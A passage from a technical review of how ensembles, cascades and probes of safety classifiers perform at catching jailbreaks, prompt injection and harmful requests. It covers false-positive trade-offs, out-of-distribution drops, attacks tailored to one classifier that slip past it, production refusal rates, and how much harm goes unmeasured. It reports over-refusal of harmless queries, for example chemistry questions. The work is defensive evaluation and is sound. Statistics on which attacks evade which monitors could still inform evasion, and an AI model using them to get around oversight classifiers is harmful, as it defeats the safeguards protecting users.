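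A few wrong labels could distort the low flag rates on ordinary prompts, and the lower the rate, the larger the effect. Kramár and colleagues treat all 33,132 of these prompts as unrelated to cyberattacks. Flash flagged 0.25% of them (the unrounded figure), or about 83. If one in a thousand of the prompts were in fact an attack and Flash caught 90% of those attacks, about 30 of the 83 flags would be correct rather than false alarms.

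#### The weighted error

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one number. False alarms on ordinary prompts get a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard prompts 2. Their published results match a calculation that first averages the rates in each of these three groups. For Flash, it is

(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57 ≈ 2.04%

These weights reflect a judgment that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, one missed attack is about as bad as 100 false alarms on ordinary prompts. They also make the result sensitive to a few prompts. Flash's false alarm rate of 0.7% on long ordinary prompts comes from 6 false alarms out of 812, and those 6 account for about 0.3 of the 2.04 points.

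Which component is best depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim may date from an earlier version, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, and thresholds chosen to suit them, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The probe they name in the text has an error of 0.95%, still slightly higher than Pro's.

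So to show an ensemble gain, the cascade has to beat Flash under the final weights, though it would have had to beat the probe under the earlier ones.

#### The cascade

In the cascade, Flash decides only the cases that the probe scores between two thresholds. To find these thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends everything to Flash. They then let the probe decide more and more cases, working inward from both ends of its score range. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Sometimes a step lowers the error, because the probe is right on cases where Flash is wrong.

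Judging by the error rates, this should happen fairly often. The probe misses far fewer published jailbreaks than Flash and flags about half as many hard harmless prompts, but Flash is much better at catching attacks in conversations and stories. A high probe score can therefore catch a jailbreak that Flash would miss, and Flash can catch some of the attacks in stories that get inconclusive probe scores.

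In the paper's charts, the cascade has its lowest error when it sends about 8% of cases to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. That error is lower than that of either Flash or the probe. A cascade using about a fiftieth of Flash's compute also had a lower error than Flash. The share sent to Flash would probably differ in real traffic, where attacks and difficult security questions are less common than in the test.

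The lower error is limited evidence of a gain, because the method could not have shown a loss. Kramár and colleagues vary how much goes to Flash, from nothing to everything, and take the lowest error on the test data. That range includes using the probe alone and using Flash alone, so the lowest error can't be higher than that of either one. Le and colleagues tested their mixtures on data they had not used to choose the weights, and about half of the mixtures did worse than their best member.

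Kramár and colleagues defend the procedure by noting that they vary only one quantity. That limits how much luck can contribute, and a curve that dips well below both ends would still be good evidence. But they warn that the error bars are wide and that most points on the curves have overlapping intervals. The published rates and the apparent sizes of the test sets imply a margin of roughly 0.35 points either way on Flash's own error.

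Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real gain, because the cascade and Flash judged the same prompts. A paired comparison would cancel much of the noise, as in the GovTech study. The cascade's intervals are also hard to interpret. Kramár and colleagues calculate them by treating the cascade's error as an average of its components' errors, weighted by how many cases each decides. With 8% of cases going to Flash, the average is 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash's 2.04%. The formula doesn't account for the probe being most likely to be wrong on the cases sent to Flash, which is what could make a cascade better than both components.

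Chance in training also affects the results. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical version, this lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, though the median reduction was only 0.3. The selected probe and Flash differ by 0.6 points. The cascade's saving in compute doesn't depend on these small differences, and is the better-supported reason to use it.

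### Labeled logs of real conversations

Both studies use real prompts only for the harmless cases. A labeled log of conversations also has real harmful cases, and ToxicChat, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, is an early example. They drew a random sample of prompts that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four researchers labeled the prompts, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least three of them agreed. About 7% of the prompts were toxic by this rule. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) reports that the test portion contains 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts, of which 91 are jailbreak attempts.

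Single classifiers do badly on ToxicChat. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, which missed 50% to 63% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and flagged 1.4% to 5% of the harmless ones. On Aegis, a collection made for testing, the same three missed 40% to 43%, with similar false positive rates.

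Newer results show an even wider gap, but part of it comes from the measure. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores for four open classifiers:

| Classifier | Aegis-2.0 prompts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-2B | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.71 | 0.26 |

F1 falls when harmful prompts are rarer, even if the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A classifier with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.80 when half the prompts are harmful, but 0.59 when 7% are. Prevalence alone is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 0.4 or 0.5. The setup also affects F1. The error rates in the 2024 paper imply an F1 of about 0.46 for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.30 in the table.

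Some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits ToxicChat and traces many mismatches to the dataset's separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking. If a user attempts a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses, a classifier that judges the prompt should flag the exchange, while one that judges the outcome should not. In an ensemble with both kinds of classifier, the two would disagree about such an exchange without either being wrong.

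Lin and colleagues report that the annotators agreed 96% of the time, but the labels are less certain than that figure suggests. Two people who each marked 7% of prompts as toxic at random would agree on about 87%. The annotators disagreed on about 4% of prompts, which is more than half the number of toxic prompts.

The results above are for single classifiers. Most studies of ensembles address other questions. *R²-Guard* (2024) includes an ensemble among its baselines and reports better results from a system that feeds the outputs of the same category classifiers into logical rules, for example about how categories of harm imply one another. The paper scores both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages over all thresholds and so doesn't give the gain at any one false positive rate.

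*AEGIS* (2024) describes an ensemble that adjusts its members' weights as it runs, to follow changes in the traffic. Its method belongs to a family with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over time the ensemble's average loss comes close to that of the best single member or falls below it. The ensemble gain therefore won't stay clearly negative, but it may not be positive. The method also needs feedback on which decisions were right, which live traffic doesn't supply.

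Zhao and colleagues come closer to answering the question by running two toxicity classifiers on WildChat. They suggest that using several tools can increase recall, but the pair also flagged more turns than either classifier alone. To measure any gain from combining them, someone would have to lower one classifier's threshold until it flagged as many turns as the pair, then label the turns flagged by each method.

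ToxicChat already has the labels for such a comparison, but it is too small to detect small gains. If an ensemble and its best component disagree on a tenth of the 362 toxic prompts, the difference in recall has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so only a gain of more than about 3 points could be distinguished from chance. For the 91 jailbreak attempts alone, the gain would have to be more than 6 points. The number of harmless prompts also limits how low a false-positive rate can be used. A threshold that flags 1% of them depends on about 47 prompts, which is workable, but at the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues use, it would depend on about 5.

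## Tests on data the ensemble was not built for

Most of the experiments described so far test an ensemble on data from the same sources as its training data. In a stricter design, researchers train on all their datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat until they have left out each dataset once. An ordinary random split puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test portions, so a classifier can score well just by recognizing which dataset an example comes from.

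To measure an ensemble's gain this way, researchers must not use the left-out dataset to train the components or to choose the weights and threshold. They can then compare the gain on that dataset with the gain on a random split.

### How much a single classifier loses

Fomin applied this design to probes trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, with about 105,000 examples in total. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, the drop mentioned earlier. This means the probe scores a random harmless prompt higher than a random attack about 1 time in 11, instead of 1 time in 250. The drop was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points on two small Qwen models.

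Six of these datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label text correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. This shortcut can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

Pooling scores across datasets may exaggerate the drop in AUROC. The scores for each left-out dataset come from a differently trained probe, and Fomin ranks them all together. If one probe scores everything higher than another, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. This affects ordinary cross-validation less because its probes are trained on nearly identical data.

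The false positive rate also varied widely across the left-out datasets. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 0.4% of one set of harmless instructions but 17.4% of a collection of company emails. As with Karne's WildChat thresholds, a fair comparison on new data requires resetting the thresholds.

Fomin's AUROC results are for single classifiers, so they show that performance drops but don't show whether an ensemble's gain shrinks. If an ensemble and its best component both lose 8 points, the gain stays the same.

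### The gain on left-out agent benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson measured the ensemble's gain by training their probes on five of their six benchmarks, about 7,900 trajectories, and testing them on every trajectory in the sixth. They chose the ensemble's configuration by leaving out each of the five training benchmarks in turn, which favors settings that transfer to new benchmarks. The table gives the ensemble's gain over the single probe in points of macro-F1.

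| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, ordinary split | Qwen3-4B, left out | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary split | Llama-3.1-8B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | +2.0 | +4.7 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| TraceSafe | +11.2 | +6.6 | +10.4 | about −3 |
| ATBench | +1.5 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +13.4 |
| ASSEBench | +3.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | +4.1 | −0.4 | +5.2 | +11.4 |
| AgentDojo | +5.9 | −6.7 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
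| Mean | +4.7 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +3.9 |

The mean gain fell by 4.0 points on Qwen, nearly to zero, and stayed about the same on Llama, rising by 0.4 points. Both estimates are imprecise because the gains differ so much between benchmarks. The standard error across the six benchmarks is about 2 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama.

The mean Llama gain is also less reassuring than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from ATBench and OpenAgentSafety. The single probe scored 45.1 and 47.5 on these benchmarks, where random guessing would score about 50. A probe can score that low because its threshold is badly placed for the new data, even if it still ranks unsafe trajectories fairly well. As on the ordinary split, some of the gain may therefore come from the ensemble's tuned threshold. Reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, for both the probe and the ensemble would help settle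 this.

The ensemble's lead on TraceSafe with Qwen has a similar problem, because both classifiers did worse than random guessing. The ensemble scored 48.3 and the single probe 41.7, a gain of 6.6 points.

Both methods' scores fell by far more than the gap between them. The single probe's mean fell from 80.7 to 62.6 on Qwen and from 81.6 to 58.3 on Llama, and the ensembles fell by a similar amount. All the members of each ensemble use the same underlying model, so their errors may be similar. A variant whose members each combine information from many layers kept more of its advantage. It beat the single probe by 3.1 points on Qwen and 5.2 on Llama with left-out data, compared with 5.5 and 3.8 on the ordinary split.

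### A comparison from hallucination detection

Research on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes make, offers a larger comparison. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) used labeled answers to train rules, such as logistic regression, that combine many scores estimating whether a model's answer is right. Some scores measure how well ten sampled answers to the same question agree. Others use the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, or ask a model to judge the answer.

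On familiar data, the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of language model and dataset. The average gain on the five datasets of short questions was about 0.03.

Chauhan and colleagues trained the combining rule on one dataset, such as a collection of math problems, and applied it to another from the same field. The ensemble was ahead in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2, and behind by at most 0.02 in the other 3. On familiar data, it was ahead in 26 of the same 28 settings, excluding four that had no companion dataset. The transferred ensemble scored at most 0.03 below one trained on the test dataset's own field and source, and in 13 settings it lost nothing.

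The baseline was demanding because it was the single score that did best on the test data. But the ensemble result was also the best of four combining rules in each setting, which favors the ensemble. Differences of 0.01 in AUROC shouldn't carry much weight, because the reported results contain an inconsistency of that size. For one model and dataset, the best score that needs only text has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best score of any kind has 0.818. That should be impossible on identical data, since scores of any kind include those that need only text.

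This is only an analogue for safety classification, and probably an optimistic one. Only the combining rule was fitted to the training dataset. The scores it combined needed no such training, so they could not overfit that dataset, whereas the components of a safety ensemble are usually trained classifiers. Moving from one set of math problems to another is also a mild change, and nobody wrote the problems to fool the detector. Chauhan and colleagues did not test larger changes, such as training on math and testing on factual questions.

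Their results do suggest that variety among components matters, although they tested this only on familiar data. Ensembles of six similar scores, all based on the probabilities of a single answer's words, beat their best member in 11 of 20 settings, while ensembles of the more varied scores computed from text alone did so in 19.

### Whether components fail together

An ensemble might still work on new data because different things fool its components, or it might fail because the new data fool all of them at once. The normal model from earlier sections shows how each case would change the gain. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, have 90% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate and r = 0.3, and a new kind of attack scores 2 standard deviations lower on one or both of them.

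| New attacks score lower on | Recall of A | Recall of B | Recall of the average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| Both | 24% | 24% | 44% | 20 |
| B only | 90% | 24% | 86% | −4 |
| A for half the attacks, B for the other half | 57% | 57% | 86% | 29 |

When both classifiers fail, the gain in points grows, but the ensemble still misses more than half of the new attacks. A large gain on new data therefore does not prove that the classifiers made up for each other's failures.

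When only B fails, averaging does slightly worse than A alone. But a developer can't know in advance which classifier a new attack will fool, and a developer who had kept only B would catch 24% instead of 86%. The ensemble gain doesn't include this protection against keeping the wrong classifier, because it is measured against whichever component turns out to be best on the new data.

#### Components with different weak points

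Several of Fomin's results resemble the last row of the table. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that read the last token of the user's message caught 71% of one left-out set of attacks and 43% of another. A probe that read a slightly later token caught 29% of the first set and 65% of the second. The choice of model mattered even more for one dataset of attacks on AI agents, where a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

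Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard, and the published rates allow a rough estimate of how the two would perform as an any-flag pair. With the probe at its stricter threshold, the pair would flag at most 6.7% of harmless prompts, close to the 6.8% that the probe flags alone at its looser threshold. The pair's recall must fall within the ranges below.

| Kind of attack | Probe alone | Pair, possible range | Pair, if misses are independent |
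|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 69.7% | 97.4–100% | 99.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 59.5–88.4% | 71.2% |
| Instructions hidden in documents or tool output | 66.7% | 53.1–80.5% | 66.0% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 79.2% | 68.7–83.9% | 73.5% |
| Mixed | 83.3% | 74.9–100% | 84.6% |

If the probe's misses were independent of Llama Guard's, the pair would do much better on plain harmful requests, about the same on three other kinds of attack and worse on extraction. Llama Guard alone catches 97.4% of the plain requests, so the pair would barely improve on it if all the traffic were plain requests. Like the earlier ensemble of specialists, the pair would gain mainly on traffic that mixes several kinds of attack. Fomin left each test dataset out of the probe's training but used Llama Guard as released, so Llama Guard may have been trained on some of this data.

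Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, added a second model to a safety classifier and tested the result on 13 left-out datasets. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples from the other datasets, then asked it whether each of the classifier's decisions was right. Reversing every decision that GPT-5.4 judged wrong turns the two models into an ensemble. The best of three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 gave the following accuracy.

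| Safety classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after correction | Datasets on which accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

These gains are measured against the original classifier, which may not be the better component. GPT-5.4 might match the ensemble's accuracy by classifying the prompts on its own, in which case the ensemble would gain nothing over its better component. The datasets are also public, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on them, even though Faulkner and colleagues kept them out of the examples.

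A second model that had to learn the task from the other datasets helped less. When Faulkner and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the correcting model, accuracy rose by 6 points for Granite Guardian but fell by about 2 points for Qwen3Guard and 1 for gpt-oss-safeguard. They also found that their correcting models shared some errors, so adding more models of the same kind would leave some failures uncorrected.

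#### Components that get worse together

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

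The two sets differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as in novelty. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while about 500 of the published prompts are harmless. A classifier that catches 20% of harmful prompts and passes 98% of harmless ones would drop from about 50% accuracy on the published prompts to 25% on the new ones because of the mix alone.

For Qwen3Guard, however, the change in the mix explains little. It must have caught at least 85% of the harmful published prompts to score 91.0%, and at most 36% of the harmful new ones to score 33.8%. Young suspects that some classifiers had trained on the published prompts. The drop may also come from the new set's business requests and policy edge cases, which a classifier's own policy may treat differently from Young's labels.

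All ten classifiers got worse, which is evidence against the idea that variety reliably protects an ensemble, although the wide range in the sizes of their drops supports it. Accuracy figures can't settle the question, because two classifiers that each miss 60% of attacks may have anywhere from a third to all of those misses in common. A developer who picked a single classifier for its score on the published prompts would have chosen the one whose score fell to 33.8%. An ensemble can reduce the harm from that kind of mistake.

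#### Attacks on one component

A second classifier should help most when an attacker has tailored an attack to the first. The any-flag test described earlier, from *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* by Jun Wen Leong, covers this situation with 49 attack prompts that had already got past one classifier. The best single added classifier caught 93.9% of them, the best pair caught 98.0%, and all three together caught no more than the pair.

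Leong set each added classifier's alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it, and did not raise the threshold when combining classifiers. Two added classifiers made two more catches than one, but may therefore raise nearly twice as many false alarms. The third made no further catches, so it can only have added false alarms.

Variety in design made no clear difference. The best single addition, which caught 46, has the same architecture as the attacked classifier, while Llama Guard, which has a different one, caught 37. The added classifiers differed in design, but the attack had targeted none of them. When Leong targeted two classifiers of the same design at once, 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged got past both. These percentages are rough because they come from one author's experiments on few prompts, and they provide little evidence about attacks not tailored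 to a particular classifier.

Another test in the same paper covers four classifiers and several changes in the data. For each prompt, the system lists the labels it can't rule out. Leong calibrated it on harmless prompts so that the list should include the right label about 90% of the time. The next figures give the share of harmful prompts for which the list still included "harmful".

| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Attack tailored to DeBERTa |
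|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 39.5% | 58.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0% | 36.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0% | 17.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 19.0% | 47.0% |

Paraphrasing hurt all four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation must have ruled out "harmful" for at least the same 24% of the paraphrased prompts, even with the least possible overlap between them. The tailored attack affected the classifiers less evenly, and Text-Moderation still did about as well as intended.

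The paraphrasing result overstates the problem somewhat. In roughly 14% to 20% of the examples that Leong checked, the model that was meant to write the paraphrase returned a refusal instead. A classifier that marks such a refusal as harmless is right, but the labels count this as an error. Still, refusals on that scale can't account for rates as low as 17.5%. Whether components fail together seems to depend on how the data changed. A rewording that makes one text classifier miss harm may make others miss it too, while an attack tuned to one classifier is more likely to leave another unaffected.

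### Noticing that the data have changed

Developers could reset thresholds or retrain an ensemble when its data change, but they first have to notice the change. Leong tested a drift detector that compares a classifier's recent scores with stored scores from harmless prompts and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ. The alarm prompts the developer to check the system but doesn't block any user.

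The detector raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless prompts like the stored ones. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture of prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, that were also meant to be harmless. It fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the detector on a representative sample of the mixture. The mixture came from existing datasets rather than live traffic. The test also covered only one classifier, so an ensemble's combined score might drift more or less.

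The mixture was also milder than it sounds, because Leong first removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. If most of the removed creative writing was harmless, an increase in users writing fiction would make the safety classifier wrongly flag many more prompts, whether or not the drift detector registered the change.

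## What deployed systems report and what they cannot show

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real users' queries for four of its safety systems, the same designs that red-teamers attacked in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues list these rates alongside each system's compute use.

| System | Protected model | Refusal rate on production traffic | Compute relative to the previous generation |
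|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: one classifier for prompts, one for responses | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe ensemble | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Out of a million queries, the probe ensemble would refuse about 500, the single exchange classifier 380 and the cascade 360. These differences don't isolate the effect of combining classifiers, because the systems protected different models, whose users may ask different things. The cascade and the probe ensemble also use external classifiers built on newer models than those in the first two systems.

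Setting thresholds on the same data doesn't make the production refusal rates comparable either. Anthropic set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, yet in production one refused almost twice as many queries as the other. The gap between the exchange classifier and the probe ensemble is smaller, so a change in traffic could easily account for it.

### The shadow deployment

According to one part of the paper, the probe ensemble's rate comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to a caption, all four rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, so the exact source is a little unclear. If it is the shadow deployment, 0.05% is the share of queries that the system would have refused, and attackers had no feedback to help them adapt to the system.

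The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, or about 55,000 of every million queries. The classifier flagged about 500 of those and cleared the rest, more than 99%.

The system needed about a fortieth of the single exchange classifier's compute. Its eightfold saving over the cascade has two likely sources. In the cascade, the first-stage classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost and escalated about 10% of traffic. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%, and escalating 5.5% instead of 10% cuts the rest by almost half:

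27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5%

This matches the reported figure. The fortyfold saving over the exchange classifier is less clearly due to the ensemble, because an updated classifier and better software had already cut the cost of a single classifier to a third. Compared with a single classifier with those improvements, the saving is about fourteenfold.

### Where the figure of 0.38% comes from

In its announcement, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of all queries, so it includes any correct refusals.

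The 0.38% comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, who tested an earlier pair of classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The two figures measure different things:

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Extra refusals compared with the same model without classifiers | All queries that the system would refuse |
| Data | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of traffic |
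| Harm covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Classifiers | One for prompts, one for responses | Probe and exchange classifier |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

An increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations is a net 19 refusals. If that count is subject to ordinary chance variation, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The unit may also matter. If every conversation contains five queries and the system refuses one query in each affected conversation, 0.38% per conversation is 0.076% per query. The increase can also understate the total refusal rate, because it excludes conversations that the model would have refused anyway.

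The size of the drop depends on the starting point. Sharma and colleagues also built a version that covered all four kinds of weapons, which refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The prototype that their red-teamers attacked refused about 44%. The drop to 0.05% is 97% from the first of these and 99.9% from the second. It is 32% from the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design. But the probe ensemble's refusal rate is 32% higher than that of the single exchange classifier.

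About 0.31 points of the 0.33-point drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore occurred between two versions of the same two-classifier design, without any change from one classifier to several. Stricter limits on refusals probably explain part of this. Sharma and colleagues allowed their system to refuse up to 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, while Cunningham and colleagues set the limit at 0.1%. The original system was also an ensemble, so the comparison has no single-component baseline.

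None of these production figures include recall, so a lower refusal rate may reflect only a higher threshold.

Sharma and colleagues report results for the parts of one system separately, but only on attacks. On a sample of red-team prompts, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. These results are for the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. They don't report how much of that 44% each classifier caused, so the drop from 2% to 0.5% isn't a gain measured at an equal false positive rate.

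### Reports from other developers

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues write that their experiments informed this deployment. But they compared the cascade with its components on the test sets described earlier, not on live traffic.

*SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial content-moderation system that has run for several months. A classifier made of decision trees flags traffic, and a larger model judges only the flagged cases. The larger model released about 20% of the tree model's false positives and automatically escalated about 10% of all flagged cases. The developers withhold absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, and they present the figures as evidence that the system works in production, not as a measured effect. Like other cascades that only recheck flagged cases,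 the system can reduce false positives but not raise recall.

OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that decides whether an exchange concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document about the model's safety tests, lists a conversation monitor among the safeguards against cyberattacks. But the card's estimates of harm on traffic are for the model without these extra layers.

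To make those estimates, OpenAI took de-identified conversations that resembled recent traffic to GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the new answers automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns, or 1 in 1,800, would potentially violate its harassment policy. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had estimated 0.047% for that model, using conversations with an older one. The two estimates use different traffic, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse. Both measure prevalence, the amount of harm that later safeguards would have to catch, so they don't show how much those safeguards do catch.

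OpenAI calls this method experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. The method's estimates for GPT-5.4 Thinking differed from that model's production data. Even so, the estimate is probably far closer to ordinary use than OpenAI's harder benchmark, which was built around real cases that earlier OpenAI models handled badly. On that benchmark, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers in the harassment category were unsafe, about 300 times the estimated rate on ordinary traffic.

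### What a flag rate leaves open

Very different classifiers can have the same flag rate. Each row of the next table describes a hypothetical system that flags 500 of a million exchanges, or 0.05%.

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 90% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 490 | 10% | 0.049% | 2% |
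| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 0.010% | 80% |

When harm is rare, the flag rate gives an upper limit on the false positive rate, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Anthropic's system can't have refused much more than 0.05% of harmless queries. But the rate may be much higher for some users. If chemistry questions make up 1% of queries and account for every false alarm, an overall rate of 0.05% means the system refuses 5% of chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions.

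If reviewers check all 500 flagged exchanges, they can calculate precision and the false positive rate. They still can't calculate recall, because they don't know how many harmful exchanges the system passed. Watching the flag rate over time doesn't solve this, because harm that gets past a classifier is counted as passed traffic and leaves the number of blocked cases unchanged (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026, *Regime-Conditional Verification*).

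#### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. Classifier A catches 70 of them and classifier B catches 60, including 50 that A also catches, so together they catch 80. Leaving false alarms aside, adding B raises recall from 70% to 80%.

Reviewers who check only flagged exchanges find 80 harmful cases. If they treat these as all the harm there is, A appears to have 87.5% recall and the pair 100%. The pair would appear to have 100% recall however many attacks it missed, because reviewers never see the cases that both classifiers miss. This error, called verification bias, also inflates the measured improvement from 10 percentage points to 12.5. In general, the apparent improvement equals the true one divided by the pair's recall, so the exaggeration is worst for ensembles that miss the largest share of attacks.

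Reviewing flagged cases can still show how an ensemble's recall compares with that of its components. The pair caught 80 harmful exchanges and A caught 70, so the pair's recall is 80/70, or 1.14, times A's. The total number of harmful exchanges cancels out. For this comparison, the developer would match the false positive rates of the ensemble and its components, and reviewers would check everything that any of them flagged. The ratio would not show how high either recall is, though, since 1.14 could mean a rise from 70% to 80% or from 7% to 8%.

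A shadow deployment of a cascade provides only part of the data needed to work out what each classifier would have flagged alone. In Anthropic's system, the probe scores every exchange, so the developers could work this out for the probe from complete logs. The external classifier scored only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalated, so they would also have to run it on the other 94.5%, or on a random sample of them.

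### Estimating how much harm gets through

To estimate recall, developers need some information about harmful exchanges that the system let through. They can get it in several ways, each of which replaces the missing labels with a different assumption.

#### Labelling at random

The simplest method is to label a random sample of all traffic. It requires no assumptions about the classifiers, only correct labels and a sample that represents the traffic of interest.

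Measuring recall on real traffic takes a huge number of labels when harm is rare. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, finding about 100 harmful ones takes about a million labels. At one minute per label, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work. Even then, an estimated recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If an ensemble and its best component disagree on 10 of the 100, the difference in their recall has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so only a gain of more than about 6 points could be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about ten million labels.

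More common harms take less work. At the 0.056% that OpenAI estimated for harassment, about 180,000 labels would yield 100 cases.

#### Sampling by score

Developers need fewer labels if they sample more heavily where harm is more likely and correct for this afterwards. If reviewers label one in five exchanges from a group, each harmful case they find there counts as five.

Suppose a cascade with Anthropic's escalation and flag rates processes a million exchanges, and reviewers find the following:

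| Group | Exchanges | Labeled | Harmful cases found | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | all 500 | 80 | 80 |
| Escalated but not flagged | 54,500 | 10,900 (1 in 5) | 3 | 15 |
| Never escalated | 945,000 | 9,450 (1 in 100) | 0 | 0 |

With about 21,000 labels instead of a million, the estimated recall is 80/95, or 84%. The reviewers found no harmful exchanges among the 9,450 they sampled, but the other 935,550 could still include some. The 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is about 3 in 9,450, or 300 cases in the whole group, so recall could be as low as 20%. If the reviewers had found one harmful case in the sample, it would have counted as 100, and the estimate would have fallen from 84% to 41%.

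The method assumes that every exchange has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. It is useful in practice only if few harmful exchanges get very low scores, but the attacks that defeat the classifier most completely are the ones that get such scores. Developers can reduce the problem by sorting the lowest-scoring group with a model outside the ensemble and labeling more of the exchanges it flags. They still need to sample the rest at random in case both models miss the same attacks.

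#### Planting test attacks

A developer can send known attacks through the live system from its own accounts and count how many the system flags. The labels are certain, and a few hundred attacks are enough to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the system flags all of 300 attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for attacks like these is about 1%.

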